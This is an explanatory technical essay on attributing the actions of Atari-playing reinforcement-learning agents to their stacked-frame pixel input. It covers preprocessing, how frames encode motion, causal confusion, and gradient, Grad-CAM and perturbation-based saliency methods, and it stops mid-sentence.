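# Explaining a game-playing agent's actions from stacked video frames: what attribution to visual input can and cannot show

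## What goes into a game-playing agent, and what comes out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, using a numerical reward to tell good outcomes from bad. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a trained neural network. When the environment is a video game, the network usually receives only the pictures on the screen, not the positions of the ball or the opponent, and it picks a button to press several times a second. Attribution is the attempt to identify which parts of those pictures were responsible for the choice. Researchers first developed most attribution methods for networks that label photographs. These methods are awkward to apply to an agent, partly because of what it takes in and what it puts out.

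### Pong, Breakout and the loop

The usual test bed is the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) wraps an emulator of the console so that a program can play dozens of its games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) recommend the games because they are varied, people find them challenging, and their designers had no stake in AI research and so could not have biased them towards a particular method.

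Pong and Breakout are two of the simplest. In Pong, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent moves the right-hand paddle against a computer-controlled paddle. It gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle. In Breakout, according to the Foundation's *Breakout* page, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top of the screen. It earns points for each brick it destroys and has five lives.

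At each step of play, the emulator shows the agent a frame, which is one still picture of the screen. The agent picks an action, and the emulator advances the game and returns the next frame and a reward, the change in score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, the first deep network to learn such play from raw pixels. Using the same design for every game, it beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. The network never had access to the emulator's memory. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) points out that this memory holds the true state of the game in only 1,024 bits. A frame therefore takes up much more data than the state, yet shows only part of it.

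During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced each reward with its sign (+1, 0 or −1), which affects what an explanation can sensibly claim. Breakout bricks of different colours are worth different numbers of points, but an agent trained this way gets the same reward for any of them. If a heat map highlights the higher-scoring bricks, their extra points are therefore a poor explanation.

The original ALE is also fully deterministic. Every game starts in the same state, and the agent's actions determine everything after that. As Machado and colleagues warn, an agent can then score well by memorising a good sequence of button presses, and such an agent would have no visual reasons for its actions to explain. They propose "sticky actions", where the emulator ignores the new action and repeats the previous one with some probability, commonly 0.25.

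### Policies, values and the network's outputs

An agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to turn its input into an action. A policy usually assigns a probability to each action, so π(a | s) is the probability of action a given input s. Strictly, s should be the full state of the game, but in practice it is whatever the network receives.

Training pushes the agent towards a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

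Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a point that arrives 60 decisions from now adds 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, to the return. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the other standard quantities from it, with E for the average over chance:

- The state value, V(s) = E[Rₜ | sₜ = s], is the return to expect from s if the agent follows its policy.
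- The Q-value, Q(s, a) = E[Rₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], is the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse that action is than the policy's average.

Suppose the ball in Breakout is falling a little to the left of the paddle. Ignoring the fire button, invented Q-values for this state might be 0.6 for left, 0.5 for staying put and 0.1 for right. If the policy chooses these actions with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the state value is the weighted average, about 0.53. The advantages are then about +0.07, −0.03 and −0.43, so most of the Q-value for left reflects the value of the state rather than the choice to move left.

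The probabilities themselves come from logits, the network's raw action scores. If z(a) is the logit of action a, then

π(a | s) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. This is the softmax function. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the probabilities in the example, and so do 12, 11 and 10, because only the differences between logits count.

DQN is a value-based agent and has no logits. Its 2013 version passes the input through two convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small learned filters, and then through a fully connected layer. The final layer has one output per action, so four for Breakout. Each output estimates that action's Q-value, assuming the best possible play afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the largest. During training it also explores by acting at random, always at first and one time in ten later on. The policy and the state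 value are both implicit in the Q-values. If the agent always takes the action with the largest Q-value, the state value equals that Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is zero.

An actor-critic agent has two kinds of output. In the version that Mnih and colleagues described in 2016, a shared network produces softmax probabilities over the actions (the actor) and a single estimate of the state's value (the critic). The agent samples its action from the actor's probabilities. The critic's estimate is used in training to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but it plays no part in choosing actions during play. A heat map for the critic's output therefore explains the value estimate rather than the choice of action.

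### From the screen to the stack

The screen image passes through a preprocessing pipeline before it reaches the network. The pipeline's outline dates from 2013, and the version in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* works as follows.

1. The emulator repeats the chosen action for four frames. This is the frame skip. Running the emulator costs far less than running the network, so the agent gets through roughly four times as much play for the same computing.
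2. The code reads the third and fourth of those frames in greyscale, with one brightness value per pixel in place of a colour.
3. At every pixel it keeps the brighter of the two values. Atari games could draw an object in every other frame only, because the slow fade of 1970s television screens hid the flicker, so a single frame may lack the object altogether.
4. It shrinks the result from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84.
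5. A separate piece of code joins this image to the three before it. The network receives the four together as one block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, the frame stack.

After step 3, a bright ball moving across a dark background appears at both of its positions, so even a single processed image contains a slight trace of motion. Step 4 shrinks the screen unevenly, so each pixel of the small image covers 2.5 rows and about 1.9 columns of the original. This limits how precisely a heat map can mark a location on the original screen. The network combines the four images in its first operation, because each filter in DQN's first layer covers an 8 by 8 patch of all four at once.

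How much play does one stack cover? Number the emulator's frames from 1, starting with the first repetition of some action.

| Image in the stack | Frames over which the action repeats | Frames that enter the image |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1–4 | 3 and 4 |
| Second | 5–8 | 7 and 8 |
| Third | 9–12 | 11 and 12 |
| Newest | 13–16 | 15 and 16 |

The console draws 60 frames a second, so each four-frame decision lasts a fifteenth of a second. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) gives the same figure for a benchmark built on Sonic the Hedgehog games. The oldest and newest images are three decisions apart, or a fifth of a second. Eight of the sixteen frames never reach the network.

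At the next decision, the oldest image drops out, the other three move back one place, and a new image made from frames 19 and 20 joins the stack. Successive stacks therefore share three of their four images, and each image appears in four decisions, in a different position each time. At the start of a game, there are too few earlier images to fill the stack. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes padding with zeros, which makes the missing images black.

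Experimenters can change all of these settings, and some do. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, varied the frame skip and stack size for DQN and found large effects on its scores. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) keeps the stack of four but uses an effective frame skip of 16, so the oldest image is 48 frames, or 0.8 seconds, older than the newest. Readers need to know how old a frame is to interpret a heat map over it.

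### Where the four-frame stack still applies

The recipe is old but still in daily use. The Farama Foundation's guide sets both the frame skip and the stack to four by default, and textbooks from 2026 teach the stack, including *Learning to Play* (2026) and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*. Castro reports a widespread feeling that Atari is a "saturated" benchmark because further gains in score have become hard to find, but argues that it remains a good place to study how agents work. That seems right for explanation, because an agent that plays well and that many laboratories can rebuild is convenient to study.

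Other agents, called recurrent agents, receive one frame at a time and keep information about earlier frames in an internal state that they update at each step. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a well-known early study of saliency maps in these games, used recurrent agents that each took a single 80 by 80 frame and had a memory layer of 256 units. Its results do not necessarily hold for agents that receive stacked frames.

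World-model agents also learn to predict how the environment will change. *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dreamer family, in which a network compresses each observation and the preceding action into a compact internal state, and the agent learns its policy from imagined sequences of these states. DreamerV2 reached human-level scores on Atari this way. For a recurrent or Dreamer-style agent, an attribution map over the current picture leaves out whatever the memory contributed. The network in a plain four-frame agent receives only the 28,224 numbers.

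### How an agent differs from an image classifier

An image classifier takes one picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. A person has usually labelled the picture beforehand, so there is a right answer, and the classifier's output doesn't affect which picture it gets next.

Hardly any of this holds for the agent. Nobody has labelled the right move for each moment of Breakout. Mnih and colleagues stressed in 2013 that a reward may come thousands of steps after the action that earned it. They also noted that the targets DQN learns from depend on the network's own weights, whereas a classifier's targets are fixed before learning begins. The agent's actions also affect what it sees. Breakout does not serve the ball until the player presses fire, so an agent that never presses it will keep seeing the same idle screen.

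An attribution method takes a network, one input and one of the network's output numbers, and scores how much each part of the input contributed to that number. For a classifier, the number is normally the score of the winning label and the parts are pixels. For an agent, the parts may be the pixels of all four images, or coarser units such as patches, objects or whole frames. A saliency map shows these scores as a heat map laid over the picture.

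Nearly every part of this definition is hard to apply to a game-playing agent. The input has a time axis, so the same ball appears four times and the method has to divide the credit among its appearances. The agent's choice may depend on how far the ball has moved, which no single pixel contains. There are also several numbers one could explain, including the chosen action's Q-value, logit, probability or advantage, and the critic's estimate of the whole situation. Erasing the ball from one of the four frames creates a stack that would hardly ever occur in ordinary play, so the network's response to it may mean little. No label marks the move as right or wrong, so there is less independent evidence to check the attribution map against. People also want to understand an agent's strategy, which plays out over hundreds of decisions that each alter the next input, but a map covers only one decision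 and a fifth of a second of play.

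## What does a stack of frames tell the agent that one image does not?

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. A rising ball and a falling ball can produce the same frame, although the paddle may have to move up in one case and down in the other. This makes the game partially observable, meaning that the agent's input leaves out part of the game's state that affects what happens next. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that nearly all Atari games have moving objects, and one frame does not reveal their velocity.

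A feed-forward agent's action probabilities depend only on its current input, so they must be the same in any two states that produce the same input, however the agent was trained. Stacking frames helps because two states with the same newest image usually differ in their earlier ones.

### Working out the ball's velocity

Suppose the ball reaches the same point in two rallies. The positions below are invented and are given in pixels of the 84 by 84 image, with x counted from the left and y from the top.

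| Image in the stack | Falling ball (x, y) | Rising ball (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | (40, 30) | (40, 48) |
| Second | (44, 33) | (44, 45) |
| Third | (48, 36) | (48, 42) |
| Newest | (52, 39) | (52, 39) |

The newest images match, apart from the faint smear that preprocessing leaves along the ball's path. Subtracting each position from the next gives the velocity. For the falling ball, this is (52 − 48, 39 − 36) = (4, 3), or four pixels right and three pixels down per decision. For the rising ball, it is (4, −3). If the agent's paddle is at x = 76, the ball must travel 24 pixels horizontally, which takes six decisions, or 0.4 seconds. The falling ball will arrive at y = 39 + 18 = 57 and the rising ball at y = 39 − 18 = 21.

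Two images are enough for this calculation, but the older ones make it more accurate. If rounding shifts each position by up to half a pixel, a velocity calculated from two neighbouring images can be wrong by a full pixel per decision, which moves the predicted arrival point by six pixels over six decisions. The oldest and newest images are three decisions apart, so calculating the velocity from them cuts this error to two pixels.

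The older images also reveal changes in velocity. If p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the ball's positions in the last three images, its acceleration is the difference between two successive velocities:

a = (p₄ − p₃) − (p₃ − p₂) = p₄ − 2p₃ + p₂

Both balls in the table travel in a straight line at a steady speed, so their acceleration is zero. A ball that bounces off the top wall might have heights of 20, 17, 14 and 17. Its vertical velocities are then −3, −3 and +3, and its accelerations are 0 and +6, where the +6 marks the bounce. Calculating acceleration requires at least three images and is more sensitive to rounding than calculating velocity. Rounding can shift the acceleration by up to two pixels.

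### Features and relations

A stack therefore holds three kinds of information:

- **Features in every image.** The walls, the score and the paddles appear four times over, and any one image would supply most of what there is to know about them. Wang and colleagues note that static elements fill most of the pixels in a typical video, so successive frames are nearly identical when compared pixel by pixel.
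- **Features in only some images.** A shot that an enemy has just fired may appear in the newest image alone. Other objects blink. Hausknecht and Stone list Asteroids and Double Dunk among the games with naturally flickering objects, and preprocessing removes only the fastest flicker. Such and colleagues found first-layer filters in trained networks that respond to blinking objects.
- **Relations between images.** Velocity and acceleration belong here. Reversing the order of the falling ball's four images would keep every pixel, but the ball would now be travelling up and to the left.

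A stack of four frames omits anything that happened more than about a fifth of a second ago, unless its effects are still visible on the screen. If an enemy leaves the screen and always returns at the height where it left, a four-frame agent cannot remember where to expect it. Some information, such as the dealer's hidden cards in Blackjack, never appears on the screen. Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any of the 49 games in a standard DQN benchmark that remained partially observable with four frames, but this was their judgement about the games and they offered no proof.

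### How the network combines the images

Each image enters the network as a separate channel, much as the red, green and blue parts of a colour photograph enter an image classifier. Each 8 by 8 first-layer filter has a separate grid of weights for each image, so 256 weights in total. At each location, the filter multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results:

h = max(0, b + Σₜ Σᵤ wₜ(u) · xₜ(u))

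Here xₜ(u) is the brightness of pixel u in image t, wₜ(u) is the matching weight, and b is a constant. Because the sum runs over all four images, each filter produces a single number per location, so the later layers have no separate time axis.

The single number a filter outputs can still encode motion. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 on one pixel of the third image, a weight of 1 on the pixel two places to the right in the newest image, zero weights elsewhere, and a bias b of −1. If a one-pixel ball of brightness 1 moves between those two places, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the ball appears in only one of them, the output is 0. The filter therefore detects movement to the right at one particular speed. Erasing the ball from either image removes the whole response, so it is unclear how much of the response to attribute to each image.

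A single patch is usually too small to hold the ball's whole path. The balls in the table move four pixels sideways per decision, so a patch eight pixels wide can hold at most two of the four positions. Later layers have to reconstruct the rest of the path by combining the outputs of filters that respond to different images.

Hausknecht and Stone trained a DQN on Pong with ten stacked frames, then looked for the screens that most strongly activated each filter. Most first-layer filters detected only the paddle. Filters in the second layer began to detect ball movement in particular directions. Nearly all third-layer filters tracked the ball and paddle together, including deflections and the ball's velocity. These screens show that the network computes something about motion, but not how much its choice of action depends on that computation.

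### How much do the older images matter?

Such and colleagues found that agents trained with DQN, its descendants Rainbow and Ape-X, and the actor-critic method A2C had smaller first-layer weights on older images than on the newest one. They compared the average absolute size of the weights on each image, scaled so that the newest image's average was 1, across a sample of games with three training runs per game for each algorithm. These four methods use gradients, repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that improves the training objective. Agents trained with the two evolutionary methods, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that score well, showed no such pattern.

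The researchers suggest that the current image influences the gradients more than earlier images do. They could rule out the alternative that gradient methods shrink all weights that have little effect, because one of the evolutionary methods also penalised large weights.

Weight size is only a rough guide to what the network uses. Many of the filters repeated a similar spatial pattern across all four images, more faintly in the older ones. Such a filter could average the images or subtract one from another, and only subtraction isolates motion. A measure that ignores the signs of the weights cannot distinguish averaging from subtraction.

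In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) had already studied the question through behaviour. They recorded 10,000 games by each of 49 DQN agents, one per Atari game, and estimated how much information the current image gives about the agent's action and how much each earlier step adds. In the example above, suppose that rising and falling balls are equally common. The newest image then gives no information about whether a good player will move up or down. The image before it adds one bit, and the two older images add nothing.

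The estimates differed sharply from game to game. When Such and colleagues ranked 55 games by how large DQN's weights on older frames were relative to those on the newest, three of their top four were among the eight in which Dann and colleagues had detected use of the past. This agreement gives some support to both measures. But a result of zero does not show that a network ignores an old image, because the image may repeat information in a newer one. Each earlier step in the calculation also includes the agent's action and reward, so some of the measured "memory" may come from the agent's tendency to repeat its actions.

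### Pong with half the frames missing

Instead of stacking frames, Hausknecht and Stone built a recurrent DQN by replacing the first fully connected layer with a memory layer called an LSTM. They trained it on Flickering Pong, a version of Pong that blanks each frame with probability 0.5. They also trained an ordinary DQN with a stack of ten frames, so that both networks had the same length of history. The recurrent network scored 12.1 points on average (±2.2) and the ordinary one −9.9 (±3.3), on a scale from −21 to 21.

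This gap probably arises because the visible frames keep changing position in the stack. Ten frames form 45 possible pairs, and a filter with fixed weights on one pair will often receive a blank frame. Missing information can hardly explain the gap. Working out the velocity takes at least two visible frames, and a stack of ten would contain fewer than two only 1% of the time, compared with 31% (5 cases out of 16) for a stack of four. A stack can therefore contain the ball's velocity without the network making good use of it.

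Pong was also an outlier among the ten flickering games that Hausknecht and Stone tested. They found no systematic advantage for the recurrent network across the ten, and on Beam Rider it scored 618 while the ordinary DQN scored 1,686.

### The agent's own actions and the copycat problem

The agent's paddle moves too, and comparing neighbouring images shows which way, so a stack of four shows roughly the agent's last three moves. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the game's six actions produce only three paddle motions (up, down and none), each with or without the fire button. The stack therefore does not show whether the agent pressed fire. It also does not show whether the agent pushed the paddle towards a wall it had already reached.

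This information can be useful to an agent. With sticky actions, for example, the emulator may repeat the previous action, so the best choice can depend on what that action was. In imitation learning, however, the same information causes a well-known failure called causal confusion. A network trained to predict what an expert did in recorded demonstrations can base its predictions on something that merely accompanies the expert's action, rather than on what causes it.

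*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well but drives badly, because on the road the light comes on only after the network has braked.

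The researchers created the same problem in Pong by printing the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. Imitators that saw the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than those that didn't, but scored lower when they played. With more demonstrations, the imitators without the number approached the expert's score using only two stacked frames, so two seem to be enough for strong play in Pong.

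Printing the number is unnecessary if the network can work out the action from past observations. The network can then learn to repeat its previous action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the observation history makes past actions easy to recover. For example, when a driver is waiting at a red light, repeating the previous action gives the right prediction at every step except the one where the light turns green, but a car that follows this rule never starts moving.

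Wen and colleagues tested the idea on six simulated robots, with imitators that received two successive observations of the robot's joint positions. For all six, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its previous actions than the expert's was. For the Hopper robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. They then trained the imitators to discard information about the previous action unless it also helped to predict the next one. This raised Hopper's average reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The expert had access to velocities that the imitators lacked, so copying previous actions may not explain the whole gap. The method did not significantly improve results when the input was images.

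In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that classical robot policies still depended too much on past actions, while newer diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, depended on them too little. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) nevertheless describes causal confusion as a standing hazard of imitation learning, with no fix shown to transfer from one instance to another.

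### Does this apply to agents trained by reward?

Copying the previous action works during imitation training because it usually predicts the expert's next action well. An Atari agent that learns from reward is trained on the results of its own actions. If it only repeats its last move, its paddle runs to the edge of the screen and stays there. The agent then loses points, and training shifts it towards actions that score better.

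The remedy de Haan and colleagues tried supports this reasoning. They trained a network that could act on different subsets of its input, let it play with each, and favoured the subsets that led to higher scores. In Pong, this restored the score to that of a comparable imitator that had never received the number. The chosen subset included the ball and paddles but not the number. This protection is weaker in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) explains that identifying cause and effect from such a record is often intractable.

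Even when agents learn by playing, reward removes only the shortcuts that lose points during training. Pong's computer opponent follows the ball, and Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found a correlation above 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). When they hid the opponent but left the ball visible, agents with four-frame stacks fell to the level of random play. Hiding a paddle produces unfamiliar images, which could lower performance by itself. But according to *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), performance also drops when the opponent remains visible and only stops moving as the ball approaches the agent. The agents had apparently learned to use the opponent's paddle in place of the ball, which doesn't lose them points in normal play.

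Causal confusion therefore occurs in agents trained by reward, but its copycat form should be much less common. None of these experiments isolates how much such an agent uses its own last action in Atari, and an agent could use it moderately and still score well. If a heat map highlights the agent's own paddle in an older image, the network may be responding to the paddle's position, its velocity or the action that moved it, and the map alone cannot show which.

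## How are maps of the important pixels made?

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a study of how researchers use saliency maps of game-playing agents, sorts the maps into four types. Jacobian maps are made from derivatives, perturbation maps are made by altering patches of the screen, object maps are made by erasing whole objects, and attention maps are made from weights that the network calculates as it plays. Relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network layer by layer, is a fifth type.

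When researchers apply one of these methods to a stack of four frames instead of a single photograph, they have to decide whether to alter one frame or all four, and whether to draw one map or four. Papers often don't report these choices, although the choices change what the map means.

### Gradients

The simplest map comes from a derivative. For an output f, such as a Q-value, and the brightness xₜ(u) of pixel u in image t, the derivative

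gₜ(u) = ∂f / ∂xₜ(u)

measures how quickly f changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The full set of derivatives is the Jacobian. Calculating it takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, the same operation that gradient-based training uses, and yields all 28,224 numbers at once.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, interpret these derivatives as the weights w in a linear approximation of the Q-value. Very close to the current input, the Q-value is approximately Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b. The pixels with the largest weights need the smallest change to shift the Q-value by a given amount.

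*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) drew such maps for a variant of DQN that splits into two streams after its convolutional layers. One stream estimates the state value, the other estimates the advantage of each action, and the network combines them into Q-values. The maps show the absolute values of two sets of derivatives with respect to the input s: |∇ₛV(s)| for the state value and |∇ₛA(s, a*)| for the advantage of a*, the action with the largest advantage. Both have the same dimensions as the input, so every frame gets its own map. For display, the researchers put the greyscale game images in the green and blue channels of a colour picture and the saliency in the red channel.

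Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used the Jacobian of an ordinary DQN in a viewing tool. A user clicks on a recorded state and sees the game image with the saliency map on top. Their description of the maps does not explain how they combined four sets of derivatives into one overlay, and the method affects what the map shows. For example, a filter might detect change by subtracting one pixel's brightness in the third image from its brightness in the newest. When the filter is active, its derivatives are −1 and +1. Adding them gives zero, so the pixel disappears from the map even though the filter responds strongly to it. Adding their absolute values gives 2, which keeps the pixel but loses the difference in sign that made the filter a motion detector.

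A derivative also describes only the effect of tiny changes. The rightward-motion filter in the previous section outputs max(0, x₃ + x₄ − 1), where x₃ and x₄ are the brightness of two neighbouring spots in the last two images. If the ball appears in both spots, both derivatives are 1. If neither spot holds a ball, a slight brightening leaves the output at zero, so both derivatives are 0, even though a ball crossing the two spots would switch the filter on. Conversely, a black pixel gets a large derivative if brightening it would change the output. A highlighted patch of empty background may therefore correctly mark a place where an object's arrival would matter.

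In practice the maps are often hard to read. According to *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, gradients can point towards changes that are physically meaningless and lead away from any image the game could produce. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) compared several methods on a dueling agent that played Seaquest, a submarine game. It describes plain gradients as very noisy and Grad-CAM as clearly highlighting the most important features. These were judgements by eye, and a clear map does not necessarily show which pixels the agent relied on.

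### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level noise by stopping the backward pass at a late layer. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata applied it to actor-critic agents in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*.

1. Run the network and keep the output of the last convolutional layer. This consists of one small grid of numbers for each filter k, written Lᵏ.
2. Take the derivative of the chosen action's logit, z(a), with respect to every cell of each grid, and average over the grid's Z cells. This gives each filter a weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z(a)/∂Lᵏᵢⱼ.
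3. Add up the grids with these weights and pass the result through a function called ELU, so that the map is ELU(Σₖ αₖLᵏ).
4. Stretch the map to the size of the input and lay it over the game image.

The original Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero in step 3, which leaves only the regions that support the action. ELU keeps negative values but squeezes them into the range between −1 and 0.

A Grad-CAM map is coarse. The version of DQN that became standard in 2015 has three convolutional layers, which reduce the 84 by 84 input to grids of 20 by 20, 9 by 9 and 7 by 7. The map for this network therefore contains only 49 numbers, and each depends on a 36 by 36 patch of all four images. If the ball is close to the paddle, the same cells cover both.

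The map also has no time axis, because the first layer has already merged the four frames. A bright area around the ball might reflect the ball's position in the newest frame, its earlier positions, or its movement between frames.

It is unclear how many frames the agents in this experiment received. Weitkamp and colleagues describe the input as a single 84 by 84 image, but they note in a footnote that a state can consist of several past observations. Their preprocessing also removed the score display in most games, so no map could have highlighted it in those games. Some of their results are puzzling, such as a Pong map that faintly covers the whole field except the ball.

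### Covering, masking and erasing

Perturbation methods alter part of the input, run the network again and measure the change in its output. They don't need access to the network's weights, so they work on any agent, but they may need thousands of runs to make a single map. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) implemented five of these methods for DQN agents on the same graphics card, so the methods' running times can be compared.

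**Square occlusion** slides a black square across the screen. If q is the Q-value of the action that the agent originally chose, the score for the pixels under the square is

S = q(original input) − q(input with the square).

If the Q-value for moving left falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when the square covers the ball, the ball scores 0.4. With single-pixel squares, a full map requires 84 × 84 = 7,056 runs, which took Huber and colleagues about 11 seconds per map. Squares of 2 by 2 pixels cut this to 2.8 seconds. At fifteen decisions a second, mapping every decision in one minute of play would still take 42 minutes.

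Covering a bright object with a black square erases it cleanly if the background is black. On any other background, the square adds a dark shape with sharp edges, and the network may respond to that shape rather than to the loss of the object.

**RISE** hides many regions at once, at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed it for image classifiers. It creates N masks, multiplies the input by each mask Mᵢ and scores pixel u by

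S(u) = (1 / pN) Σᵢ f(s ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(u),

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, Mᵢ(u) is 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, and p is the probability that a pixel stays visible. If every pixel is either fully visible or fully hidden, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is simply the average output over all the masks that leave pixel u visible. A pixel scores highly if the output tends to be high whenever that pixel is on show.

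Hiding each pixel independently can make a network behave erratically, because the changes are scattered, and it allows an enormous number of possible masks. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw each mask on a small grid, enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it to the image's size at a random offset. The enlarged masks have soft edges, so some pixels are only dimmed.

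A RISE score is an average output rather than a change in output, which can cause errors with Q-values. If the Q-value is 10 whatever the mask hides, every pixel should score 10, but some pixels happen to stay visible in more masks than others. With 1,000 masks and p = 0.5, this alone would typically shift a pixel's score by up to about 0.3, which could easily be larger than the difference between two actions' Q-values. Dividing by the number of masks that left each pixel visible, instead of by pN, would remove this error.

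Huber and colleagues chose 1,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, which took 1.5 seconds per map. The method remains in use for still images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it, with 4,000 masks on a grid of the same size, as a benchmark for methods that rely on a network's internals, including Grad-CAM.

**LIME** first divides the screen into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It blacks out random combinations of them, records the outputs and fits a simple model,

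q ≈ w₀ + Σₖ wₖvₖ,

where vₖ is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit gives more weight to inputs that resemble the original. Each weight wₖ then becomes the score of every pixel in that superpixel.

The map depends heavily on how the segmentation program draws the patches, or superpixels. If a superpixel contains both the ball and some background, both get the same score. The choice of program also affects the running time. Of the three that Huber and colleagues tried, one took at most 3.9 seconds per map, while another took up to 34 seconds.

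The researchers do not state whether the squares, masks and superpixels cover all four frames, but they probably altered the same positions in every frame. In a separate test, they uncover 84 pixels at a time and describe this as about 1.2% of the input. That matches the 7,056 positions in one frame, whereas 84 of the stack's 28,224 numbers would be 0.3%.

A moving object, however, is in a different position in each image. The falling ball in the previous section moves four pixels across and three down at every decision. If the ball is a pixel or two wide, a 2 by 2 square hides it in at most one of the four images and leaves it visible in the others. The map may then show little response to the ball, even if the network depends on it.

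**Object masking** replaces these arbitrary regions with whole objects. Iyer and colleagues find each object on the screen, paint over it in the background colour to make a new input s₀, and calculate

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a).

To find the objects, the program slides a small picture of each type across the screen and looks for close matches. In a companion paper, *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Li, Sycara and Iyer explain that they made these pictures by hand for each game. They count 2k forward passes for k objects, although k + 1 would be enough because the original input is the same every time.

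Iyer and colleagues call an object with a positive w "good" because it "gives positive future reward to the agent". But a positive w means only that the network's estimate falls when the object disappears, and that estimate may be wrong.

The agents in both papers receive four frames, but the program looks for objects only in the last one. Neither paper states which frames the program paints over. If it changes only the last frame, the network receives three frames with a moving ball and a fourth without it. If it paints the same spot in all four, it may miss the ball in the earlier frames. To remove a moving object completely, the program would have to find it separately in each frame.

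### Local blurring

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* uses a gentler change. Instead of replacing part of the picture with a solid colour, it blurs a small area, which makes the position of anything there less certain. If I is the current frame, the altered frame centred on position (i, j) is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I) ⊙ M(i, j).

A(I) is a copy of the whole frame, blurred with a Gaussian that has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M(i, j) is a bell-shaped mask centred on (i, j), with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame is mostly the blurred copy near the centre of the mask and fades back into the original further out.

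The score is half the squared change in the logits:

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (z(a) − z′(a))²,

where z(a) and z′(a) are the logits of action a before and after the blur. If a blur over the ball changes logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 1.6, 1.2 and 0.1, the score is ½(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.105. The researchers used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities did. A second map uses half the squared change in the critic's value estimate. Since squares are never negative, neither map shows whether the blurred area had raised or lowered an output.

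To save time, they blurred only every fifth position in each direction. An 80 by 80 frame then takes 16 × 16 = 256 runs, and the program enlarges the resulting map to full size. Huber and colleagues also found that running time depends on spacing. Their version, which blurs circular areas, took about 23 seconds per map with a radius of one pixel and 2.6 seconds with a radius of three.

Blurring makes a thin or small object nearly disappear, but it does not change a plain area, so empty background always scores zero. Unlike a gradient, this method therefore cannot mark a place where the absence of an object influenced the decision.

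These recurrent agents received one frame per step, and the researchers blurred only the current one:

I′ₖ = Φ(Iₖ, i, j) if k = t, and I′ₖ = Iₖ otherwise,

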